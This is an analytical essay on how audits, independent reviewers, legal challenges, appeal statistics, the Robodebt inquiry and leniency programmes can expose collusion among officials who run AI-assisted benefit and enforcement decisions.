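In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) varied the likelihood of an audit in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Local teams there were about to build roads with public money, typically around $8,800 per village. The villages did not choose or pay their auditors, who came from the national audit agency. The agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, randomly selected villages learned that the agency would definitely audit their projects. The auditors would also present their findings at an open village meeting.

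Olken measured the theft separately from the audits, sending engineers to every village to dig ten holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked workers about wages and suppliers about prices, using only sources outside the village because local suppliers might be part of the fraud. Four short test roads showed how much material disappears in honest construction. On this measure, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance but met it once Olken included smaller works such as culverts.

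Some of the misconduct seems to have shifted into hiring. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. About 30% of all households surveyed had such work. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction but did not check who was related to whom. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, although Olken found some signs of favouritism.

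Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Audits appeared to work best where the village head faced an election within two years, so the effect may depend on whether anyone can punish the people responsible.

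Outside audits can also weaken other checks. In a separate part of the experiment, Olken had hundreds of invitations distributed to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average this had little effect on total missing spending. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that among the same villages, greater participation by villagers considerably reduced missing spending in those that weren't audited but had no effect in those that were. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect an auditor to do it.

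Brazil has audited towns on a much larger scale, choosing municipalities by lottery and checking how they used federal money. It carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) counted the irregularities in the audit reports and compared towns that had been audited before with towns that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. In the paper's model, most of the reduction comes from fear of consequences other than losing an election.

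That 8% is much smaller than Olken's result, where the fall from 27.7% to 19.2% removed about 30% of the missing money. But the officials in Olken's study knew that an audit was coming, whereas the Brazilian officials had already been through one and might never face another. The Brazilian measure also includes only corruption that auditors could find, so officials who had learned to hide their fraud would look the same as officials who had stopped. And because the audits covered federal money, some corruption may have moved, unmeasured, to funds the towns raised themselves.

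### What a reviewer can re-measure in an AI decision

These studies concerned smoke, gravel and money, which can all be measured. Two auditors who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, and if one auditor's readings are always lower, he is probably cheating or incompetent. But two honest officers may disagree about whether a claimant's evidence was sufficient, because there is no such measurement to settle it.

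A reviewer can check part of an AI-assisted decision by running the score again, if the office has kept the claimant's data, the version of the model and the threshold in force that day. The rerun shows whether the system should have flagged the case, so it would catch an analyst who had secretly changed the threshold for one district. This works for an ordinary scoring model, but not for a chatbot that may answer differently each time.

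Abuse would then probably move to whatever remained hard to check. Olken found almost no inflated prices in the village accounts, even without the extra audits. Prices for sand and rock are easy to verify, so officials overstated the quantities instead. In the benefits office, colluders who expected someone to rerun the score would leave the threshold alone and exploit the caseworker's judgement of the evidence.

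A reviewer can still test that judgement by deciding the cases again without knowing what the caseworker decided. She would need a mixture of refusals and approvals so that she couldn't guess his decisions. Suppose honest people disagree about 15% of refusals (an invented figure). In a sample of ten refusals by an honest caseworker, she would disagree with one or two on average, and with five or more only 1% of the time.

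The colluding caseworker refused 40 people in a year, about 30 of them in bad faith. If the reviewer disagrees with 85% of the bad-faith refusals and 15% of the rest, she will disagree with nearly seven out of ten on average, and she has about a 93% chance of disagreeing with at least five out of ten. He makes ten refusals in three months, whereas the simplest statistical test described earlier needed about four months of his cases for an 80% chance of detection.

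He can protect himself by refusing only people whose evidence is borderline. If honest reviewers would disagree with half of those refusals, her chance of finding five or more falls to about 40%. Rereading the file also won't help if he has removed documents from it. Olken's engineers solved a similar problem by asking suppliers outside the village. A reviewer could write to a few claimants or their employers.

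The accuracy bonus from Gujarat is harder to copy because auditors there earned more for matching a physical measurement. A reviewer of benefit claims could earn more only for matching another reviewer, which would reward her for guessing what a colleague would say. If both shared the office's suspicion of one district, they would agree and both receive the bonus.

### Building distrust into the rules

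Laux's six principles start from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and courts, for instance, assume that people in power may abuse it. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for the oversight of AI:

- Justification: an institution should give public reasons for using an AI system and show, ideally through experiments, that its overseers can do what it expects of them.
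- Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they don't become dependent on one developer.
- Collective decisions: several people should decide together, since one of them may have bad motives.
- Limited competence of institutions: "competence" here means authority. No oversight body should have a monopoly, and bodies with similar technical skills should check each other.
- Justiciability and accountability: people affected by a decision should be able to appeal or sue, and overseers may have to answer for negligence or deliberate misconduct.
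- Transparency: institutions should disclose how oversight works, how well overseers perform in tests, and whether the overseers themselves use AI.

Laux expects all six principles to help against wrong incentives, but he doesn't test them. The principles cover most of the six questions about a reviewer. Appeals and courts make reversal possible, and the transparency principle requires publication. The main gap is pay. Laux warns that auditors may please developers to win repeat business, but he proposes rotation as the remedy. Gujarat already had a three-year limit before the trial, and its auditors still filed false reports. When an auditor's three years were up, the plant chose the next one, so every auditor in the market had a reason to seem lenient.

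Rotation also reduces expertise, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who might keep an assignment for more than a year because they need time to understand a client's books.

Much of this conflict disappears if the people under review have no say in renewal. An auditor limited to one five-year term has time to learn the system and can't win another term by pleasing the office. Over a long term, though, she may still come to like the people she reviews or hope for a job with them. The office could have a second reviewer join halfway through each term, so that one of the two always knows the system and the other is new to it.

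### Notified bodies and internal audit

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to check whether products meet EU rules before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, it must be independent of the system's provider and the provider's competitors, and its staff must not have helped design the system or advised on it. These conflict-of-interest rules are strict, but the provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fee, as the plants in Gujarat did.

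The Act makes it harder for a provider to shop around for a favourable verdict. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they have refused. Neither rule stops a provider from going to the most lenient body first. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority does the review instead of a notified body, so the provider can't choose its reviewer.

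The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat. Internal audit means auditors whom an organisation employs to check its own work.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | Notified body | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Usually the provider | The organisation |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The provider | The organisation |
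| Who can end the work? | The plant, by hiring someone else | Not the plant | The provider can go elsewhere for a later certificate; the national authority can withdraw its approval | Senior managers or the board |
| What can the reviewer see? | What she measures on arranged visits | The same, plus unannounced back-checks | Documents, test data and, if necessary, the model | Usually most records, unless managers restrict them |
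| Who receives the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The provider; authorities also learn of refusals | Managers or the board |
| Can the reviewer reverse anything? | No, but the regulator can impose penalties | No, but the regulator can impose penalties | She can refuse or withdraw a certificate | No, she recommends |

Most offices in this account would never deal with a notified body. The Act requires no outside assessment of systems for benefits, recruitment or most other uses listed in Annex III, so providers assess their own systems. Only biometric systems on that list may need a notified body, and even then a provider that has followed the official technical standards can choose self-assessment. These rules take effect along with the postponed duties for high-risk systems.

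Notified bodies examine the system and the provider's procedures, not the officers who later use the system. A notified body could object that a system doesn't record who changed a threshold, and that objection would help a later investigator. But the body would not discover that a caseworker was refusing honest claims.

Internal auditors are better placed to discover this, even though they depend on the organisation in almost every row of the table. Their dependence matters only if it is on the people under review. If an auditor reports to the board, then the analyst, the caseworker and the complaints officer can't dismiss her or cut her budget. She also knows the office's systems and can turn up without notice. She is much less useful against a director who takes part in the scheme and sets her salary. This may help explain why, in the fraud survey described earlier, schemes by owners and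 executives lasted almost three times as long as those by ordinary employees.

### When the reviewer joins in

An independent reviewer can take a bribe, but she can also lose her independence without doing anything dishonest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes "cognitive capture", in which regulators who deal with an industry for years start to think as it does. For example, a reviewer who has spent years hearing about benefit fraud may find a caseworker's refusals reasonable.

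Back-checks work well against bribery. If back-checkers have a 20% chance of checking each reading, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of having none of them checked. Anyone who wants to buy a false report then has to bribe the back-checkers too. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that their back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors if the system had lasted longer. Drawing back-checkers at random from several organisations would make that harder. Back-checks are less effective against cognitive capture, because a second reviewer with the same training and contacts may share the first one's assumptions.

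Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers could be effective. But Gujarat's auditors competed for the business of the plants they audited, so they offered low prices and convenient results. Competition is more likely to improve accuracy if a central body assigns the work and gives more of it to reviewers who do well in back-checks. An office could also give some files to two reviewers without telling either about the other.

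Publishing the findings lets outsiders check the reviewer as well as the office. Olken's experiment in Java doesn't isolate the effect of publication, because every promised audit came with a public meeting. The Brazilian study doesn't isolate it either, but its model suggests that voters were not officials' main fear, so publication may achieve little unless prosecutors or employers act on the findings.

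Publication can expose a captured reviewer only if she publishes figures as well as a conclusion. If honest people disagree about 15% of refusals, an honest reviewer who rereads 20 of them will agree with all 20 only about 4% of the time, and with all 40 if she rereads 40 only about 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who never disagrees with one district's caseworker is therefore as suspicious as a factory auditor whose readings always fall just below the limit. But a captured reviewer who knows this can look normal by overturning three refusals in every twenty, choosing ones that don't matter to her accomplices.

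## Can the people affected expose the abuse by challenging decisions?

A claimant who loses her payments can challenge the decision even if no reviewer picks her file. She knows what evidence she sent and has a strong reason to object. If she can appeal to a tribunal outside the benefits office, neither the caseworker nor the complaints officer can close the case.

At the tribunal she can argue that her evidence was sufficient, or that the caseworker refused her for a corrupt purpose. The argument about evidence is much easier to win because it doesn't depend on the caseworker's motives, and it would also get her money back. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise her not to raise his motives. The tribunal would then correct the decision without learning that anybody had abused their power.

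If the caseworker was careful and refused only people whose evidence was borderline, she needs the argument about purpose. A tribunal that rereads such a file may well agree with the refusal, and then his reason for refusing would be the only thing wrong with the decision.

### Grounds for a challenge when nobody broke a rule

EU law calls this kind of abuse "misuse of powers". Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU's courts annul an EU institution's act on this ground, even if the institution had the power to act and followed the right procedure. The Court of Justice defines misuse of powers as acting solely or mainly to achieve an end other than the one stated, or to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe.

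In *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), a losing candidate for a senior post at the Council, one of those institutions, challenged the competition held to fill it. The court annulled the appointment because the Council had organised the competition solely to give the job to a particular official. The Council had largely conceded this, which is the hardest part of such a case to prove. Article 263 covers only EU bodies, so a claimant refused by a national benefits office has to rely on her own country's law, but many countries have a similar rule.

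English courts call it improper purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers complained about the prices the Milk Marketing Board paid them. The minister could refer such complaints to a committee, and the law didn't say when he had to. He refused, partly because a finding in the farmers' favour might have obliged him to act on it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could not use his discretion to frustrate the aims of the Act that gave it to him. The complaints officer in the benefits office has a similar power, which also looks unlimited on paper.

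*Porter v Magill* (2001) involved several people acting together. In the late 1980s, Shirley Porter, the leader of Westminster City Council in London, and her deputy, David Weeks, promoted the sale of council homes in eight marginal wards because they expected owners to be more likely than tenants to vote Conservative. Councils were allowed to sell homes, but a lawyer warned that the council couldn't confine sales to marginal wards. The council then extended the policy to the whole city while keeping its sales target for those wards. The House of Lords held that Porter and Weeks had used a public power for their party's advantage and were liable for about £26.5 million.

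American company law has a similar rule from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). A group of shareholders wanted to replace Chris-Craft's directors at the annual meeting. The directors changed the bylaws and moved the meeting about five weeks earlier, which left their opponents little time to gather votes. Delaware law allowed directors to set the date, but the state's Supreme Court restored the original one because "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". This rule protects shareholders, to whom directors owe duties, so a customer whom the company's AI system treated unfairly would need a different one.

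### Proving a purpose without the records

To annul a decision for improper purpose, the EU courts require objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the improper purpose was the main one. English courts sometimes require only that it materially influenced the decision. Mixed motives help a colluder under either test. The caseworker can say he wanted to prevent fraud, which is what his power is for, and this will sound believable if the district has some real fraud.

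The best evidence against him would be a message in which the property developer offered money or the analyst explained the new threshold. The claimant has only a letter that mentions insufficient evidence. In England, courts reviewing official decisions expect the authority to explain itself fully and frankly, and don't normally order it to hand over all its documents. Relying on the authority's explanation works if its lawyers know the truth, but colluders can lie to them too.

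American courts are stricter still. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court held that if officials recorded findings when they made a decision, a court needs "a strong showing of bad faith" or improper behaviour before questioning them about their reasoning. A claimant may therefore need strong evidence of bad faith before a court will help them find more. The holders of the cancelled humanities grants eventually got the records they needed, but they had lawyers, publicity and hundreds of others with the same grievance.

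If the decision was correct, a claimant whom the officers singled out would also have to show that they ignored the same mistake by others. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants in a crack cocaine case suspected that federal prosecutors were choosing black suspects, and asked for the government's records. They showed that the defendant was black in every such case that the local public defender's office had closed the year before. The Supreme Court refused the request because they had not identified anyone of another race whom the prosecutors could have charged but didn't. If an officer reviewed the claims of people on one street and ignored identical mistakes elsewhere, those people would have to find the other claimants without access to anybody's file.

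Outsiders can sometimes infer a decision-maker's purpose from events. Chris-Craft's directors moved the meeting after their opponents had announced a challenge, and the timing was hard to explain except as an attempt to hinder it. In *Padfield*, the judges said that if a minister gives no reason and everything points towards a different decision, a court may conclude that he had no good reason. A colluder can avoid that inference by always giving a reason.

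In 1989, a group of local voters in Westminster objected to the council's accounts. They could not have proved the purpose of the sales on their own, but they had a legal right to start an inquiry by an auditor who could. The auditor, John Magill, had the power to demand the council's papers and question its staff. The final judgment came twelve years after the objection.

### European rights to contest and to an explanation

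The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some rights that they can use before going to court. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a contract or the person's explicit consent permits such a decision, Article 22(3) entitles her to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. If a law permits it instead, as would be usual for benefits, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

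Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes much of what colluding overseers do. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an approver signs whatever the system recommends. But it probably doesn't cover refusals by a corrupt caseworker who weighs the evidence, or pretends to, and makes up his own mind. Even where the article applies, it doesn't require the human who intervenes to be independent, so the office could send the claimant back to the officer who is cheating her.

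Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in its decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. This right covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

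Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling on her own case. A caseworker who overrides a score in bad faith also may not have infringed the Act.

Both articles have applied in principle since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the chapter on remedies. People can therefore use Article 85 now for the parts of the Act already in force. A claimant probably can't rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that make the Annex III systems high-risk start on that date. The exemption for older systems may delay it further.

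An honest explanation under Article 86 could still help to expose the analyst. If the letter said that the system flagged the claim at a score of 62 and that the threshold had been 70 until March, a claimants' lawyer would want to know why it was lowered. But the article doesn't clearly require that much detail. "The system identified your claim for review, and an officer found the evidence insufficient" accurately describes the role of the system and the main elements of the decision without mentioning the change in threshold.

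### What makes a right to challenge usable

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should adopt a right to contest AI decisions. They also argue that a right stated in a few words leaves too much up to the organisation that made the decision, so they look for models in areas where the law already spells out a procedure, such as American credit card law. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing and doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The company must answer within 90 days.

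Their argument draws on due process, the American legal tradition of fair procedure. For someone facing colluding officers, four of its elements matter most:

- Notice: she has to know that the office made a decision about her and that an AI system played a part in it.
- Reasons: she needs enough detail to answer. "Insufficient evidence" doesn't tell her which payslip was missing, whereas "no payslip for June" lets her prove that she sent it.
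- An independent decider: somebody outside the group has to hear the challenge and see the original file.
- A remedy: the decider must be able to change the decision, preferably before the claimant has lost her home.

Organisations often fail to give notice of automated decisions even where nobody is hiding a crime. The Australian information commissioner's office examined 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

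People can also win a challenge without getting the result they wanted. After the dairy farmers won in the House of Lords, the committee considered their complaint and agreed with them, but the minister declined to follow its advice.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Health insurance provides some of the best figures on appeals. About 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, have Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the government's Medicare insurance. Insurers pay for some treatments only if the patient's doctor gets their approval first. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the figures don't separate those cases. A denial is also not evidence of bad faith.

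The latest complete figures, for 2024, come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, which is only about 9% of all denials.

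The share of those 3.6 million denials that were mistakes is probably lower than four-fifths, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. Appeal and reversal rates vary widely among insurers. Kaiser's patients appealed 1.6% of denials, while CVS's appealed 19.9%. Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that its patients appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51%.

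KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This doesn't show that appeals have become less successful, because the new figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers' reports also no longer have to include the number of appeals received, so the share of patients who appealed is missing.

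The same reports show lower reversal rates in two other kinds of insurance: 47% in privately managed Medicaid, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual policies. One possible explanation is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent outside reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two. The government's health inspectors have suggested that insurers look harder at an appeal when they know an outsider will see it next. The patients and treatments also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But automatic referral would stop the complaints officer at the benefits office from ending a case by dismissing it and hoping that the claimant gives up.

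### Three reversals against one caseworker

The colluders in the benefits office cause 30 extra refusals a year. If claimants appeal 10% of these and a tribunal reverses 80% of the refusals appealed, two or three people a year win a reversal (30 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 2.4) and the other 27 or 28 get nothing.

Two or three reversals won't alarm anybody who sees them one at a time. Each tribunal panel hears one claimant's case, and the office can attribute each reversal to an honest disagreement. The reversals look more suspicious once somebody sorts them by officer. Suppose the city has 20 caseworkers, one for each district, and the 19 honest ones each refuse 10 claims a year. People appeal 10% of these refusals too, and the tribunal reverses 30% of those appealed (an invented figure, lower because honest refusals are usually right). The colluding caseworker's 40 refusals include 10 honest ones like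 these.

| | Colluding caseworker | Each honest caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals a year | 40 | 10 |
| Appeals a year, on average | 4 | 1 |
| Reversals a year, on average | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of three or more reversals in one year | 51% | 0.3% |
| Chance of four or more reversals in two years | 80% | 0.3% |

Among 19 honest caseworkers, the chance that any of them has three reversals in a year is only about 5%. Three reversals against one caseworker are therefore a good reason to reopen the rest of his files, which could help people who never appealed. A reversal is more informative than an unusual refusal rate because somebody outside the office has looked at the evidence and disagreed with the decision.

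The office should also group the reversals by the official who dismissed the earlier complaint, which would show that the same complaints officer dismissed them. Grouping them by the threshold in force would show whether they began when the analyst changed it. The tribunal can group them in these ways only if its files record who took each step, and the claimant's letter may not include that information.

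Colluders can reduce the number of reversals. If claimants must complain to the office before they go to the tribunal, and half of them give up when the complaints officer dismisses their complaint, the extra refusals lead to 1.2 reversals a year instead of 2.4. The caseworker could also choose people who are unlikely to appeal, such as those who are ill, homeless or unable to read the letter. If only 2% of them appealed, he would face about one extra reversal every two years. The office may also be able to avoid a ruling by giving in just before the hearing, so a count of reversals should include those cases.

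### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. The Department of Human Services compared their benefit records with tax data that showed only yearly income, and often spread that income evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned nothing for six months while on benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other six. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden earnings while claiming. Unless she could produce old payslips or bank statements, she was likely to receive a demand for money she didn't owe.

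Many recipients appealed to an independent tribunal and won, as a right to challenge is meant to allow, but the scheme continued. The scheme used arithmetic rather than AI, and because it was itself unlawful, it isn't an example of technically compliant abuse.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way was unlawful. In 2016 and 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside several debts. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging gave too little evidence for a debt, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Royal Commission was a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge.

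Human Services did not appeal the March ruling. The official in charge of appeals told the inquiry she accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was right. She had never read it, The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years and repeatedly ruled against such debts, testified that the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. But it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

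The department kept the rulings private by not appealing, because the tribunal had two tiers and a case became public only if it reached the upper one. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department could accept a loss to one person and send the same demand to the next, who had no way to learn that somebody else had won. Nobody outside the government could gather the overturned decisions together.

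Carney also lost his place on the tribunal. He testified that this happened after he had ruled against the government on Robodebt five times (The New Daily, 2024). Whatever the reason, a tribunal member who depends on the government for reappointment is less secure than an independent decision-maker should be.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017, but this outside check also failed because officials controlled what information he received. Officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January and didn't mention the 2014 advice. They then obtained new advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, advice the Royal Commission called wrong. In late February, when the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging, a senior official withheld the 2014 advice. The department sent it a week later,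 with a false assurance that Human Services had changed its process to address the concerns.

The Ombudsman's report in April gave substantial weight to a letter from the head of Social Services, who wrote that the scheme complied with the law. He didn't know about the 2014 advice and hadn't asked. For the next two years, both departments cited the report to defend the scheme.

The scheme ended after two women took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government wiped out the first woman's debt after she sued, which left the court little to decide. In the second case, Deanna Amato's, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt had no lawful basis, more than two and a half years after the March 2017 ruling. It stopped raising debts from averages alone the same month.

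Holmes wrote in her report of "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. It argued that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated investigations would be oppressive, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered that decision and concluded that an investigation was in the public interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The investigation began in April 2025, and its hearings were private.

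On 11 March 2026 NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of Social Services who were preparing a proposal for the cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The findings don't describe an agreement between the two. The other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result of the findings. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court can't use key admissions that people made during the investigation.

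The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make reversals harder to ignore. It said that departments should identify significant tribunal rulings and report them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor should publish first-tier rulings that affect social security policy. It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that independent experts be able to examine the rules the software applies, and that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. According to NACC, the changes to the budget process and to the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in place. These changes would have made it harder to hide the 2014 advice, but publishing the tribunal's rulings would probably have mattered more to recipients, because their lawyers could then have cited other recipients' successful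 cases.

### Secret searches and favours to friends

People can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. None of the drivers whose number plates the ICE agent looked up in Savannah received a letter about the search. The Georgia police chief's former girlfriend learned of his searches only from him.

Courts differ on how to treat people who only suspect surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their calls. Since 1978, the European Court of Human Rights has allowed some people to challenge secret surveillance laws without proving that anyone watched them. Britain has a tribunal that can examine the intelligence agencies' files for a complainant who has only a suspicion.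 But most people whom a corrupt officer has looked up don't suspect anything, so they are unlikely to bring a challenge.

The police could notify people some months after a search, once the notice could no longer harm an investigation. The notice would have to go out automatically unless somebody outside the unit agreed to a delay. Otherwise, an officer who had misused a search would postpone the notice himself. Telling every driver about every camera search would be impractical, since one city's system can handle millions of searches a year. A force could instead notify only those people whom an officer had searched for by name or number plate and who never became part of a case.

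When the abuse is a favour, the person who knows about the decision is happy with it. A claimant whose friend clears his fraud flag won't appeal. If the favour takes something from a rival, as in *Giuffrida*, the rival may complain. But a false benefit claim costs each taxpayer a fraction of a penny, and courts don't usually let a taxpayer challenge somebody else's payment. English voters can object to their council's accounts, as the Westminster group did, but they have to know which item to question, and a false claim looks like any other payment in the accounts.

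## What leads a participant or colleague to report?

Officers who let a false benefit claim through know about it, while a taxpayer can't spot it in the accounts. They also know why they did it, which is hard to establish through logs, audits or tribunals. In the benefits office with three colluding officers, the caseworker may have kept the message in which the analyst explained the new threshold, and the analyst can say who was paying them. Colleagues outside the scheme may notice smaller signs, such as one officer always dismissing certain complaints within the hour. Tips exposed 43% of the cases in the fraud survey described earlier.

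Every person who joins a scheme is another possible witness against it. But in that survey, schemes run by groups lasted as long as those run by one person, so the extra witnesses may often keep quiet. Participants especially have a lot to lose by reporting it.

### What silence and confession are worth

Suppose each of the three officers expects another €20,000 from the property developer if the scheme continues, and would lose €100,000 in wages and fines if somebody exposed it. (All the figures here are invented.) If q is the chance of exposure, an officer who stays silent can expect

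20,000(1 − q) − 100,000q = 20,000 − 120,000q.

If a participant reports the scheme first, he gives up the €20,000 and pays whatever penalty the authorities still impose. Legal advice and a harder time at work also cost him, say, €10,000. He is better off reporting if he expects staying silent to leave him worse off than this.

| Penalty for the first to report | Value of reporting | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
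|---|---|---|
| Full | −€110,000 | Never |
| A quarter | −€35,000 | 46% |
| None | −€10,000 | 25% |
| None, plus a €20,000 reward | +€10,000 | 8% |

If confessing doesn't reduce the punishment, a participant is better off staying silent even when he is certain that somebody will expose him, because confessing brings the same penalty and a further loss.

With immunity, his choice depends on how much he trusts the others. If outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing the scheme and he is sure neither partner will confess, q is 10% and he stays silent. If he thinks each partner also has a 10% chance of confessing, q rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and he does better by confessing first. With only one partner, q would be 19% and he would still stay silent. His partners can make the same calculation about him, so a little suspicion can lead each of them to try to confess first.

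A heavier penalty makes smaller suspicions matter. If exposure cost €400,000, immunity would be worth taking at any chance of exposure above about 7%.

### What happened when cartels could confess

For decades, competition authorities have offered this bargain to members of cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess escapes punishment, and firms that cooperate later may get a smaller reduction. As Idowu and colleagues recount, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion.

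The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this by modelling how the number of discovered cartels should change over time. In a simplified version of the model, if 20 cartels form each year and the authorities find a tenth of the existing ones, the total settles at 200, with 20 discoveries a year. If leniency raises the share found to 15%, discoveries rise to 30 and then gradually return to 20 as the number of cartels falls. Discoveries can stay below 20 only if fewer cartels form.

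Miller applied his model to 20 years of American cases, from before and after the United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. Discoveries of cartels rose after the change and later fell, and his tests were consistent with leniency both exposing more cartels and deterring new ones. This evidence is indirect, partly because the fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better. The economist Steffen Brenner found no sign that the EU's first programme, from 1996, made collusion harder, though his data end soon after the EU revised it in 2002.

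Laboratory experiments let researchers observe cartels that nobody reports. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that when the first to report got immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even with no chance of outside detection. Only a partner could then expose a cartel, so the researchers attribute most of the deterrence to distrust between partners. The same team's earlier experiment, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), found that leniency prevented some cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. When whistleblowers could also earn a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

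These experiments mostly restricted what participants could say to each other. Leniency had no effect on cartels in a later experiment that let participants chat freely. Officers who share an office can chat all day, and the bribery experiments described earlier suggest that even a short conversation helps people coordinate.

Many firms also confess only after an investigation has begun. In the Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, this was true of 184 of the 338 leniency applications. For the United States, the economists Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall put the share at 80–90%. In the model, an investigation raises q, which makes immunity attractive. Lapenta (2023), in *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes*, a note for the OECD, therefore advises authorities to combine leniency with severe sanctions and many other ways to detect cartels. A benefits office that cut its audits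 because it had opened a hotline would probably get fewer confessions as well.

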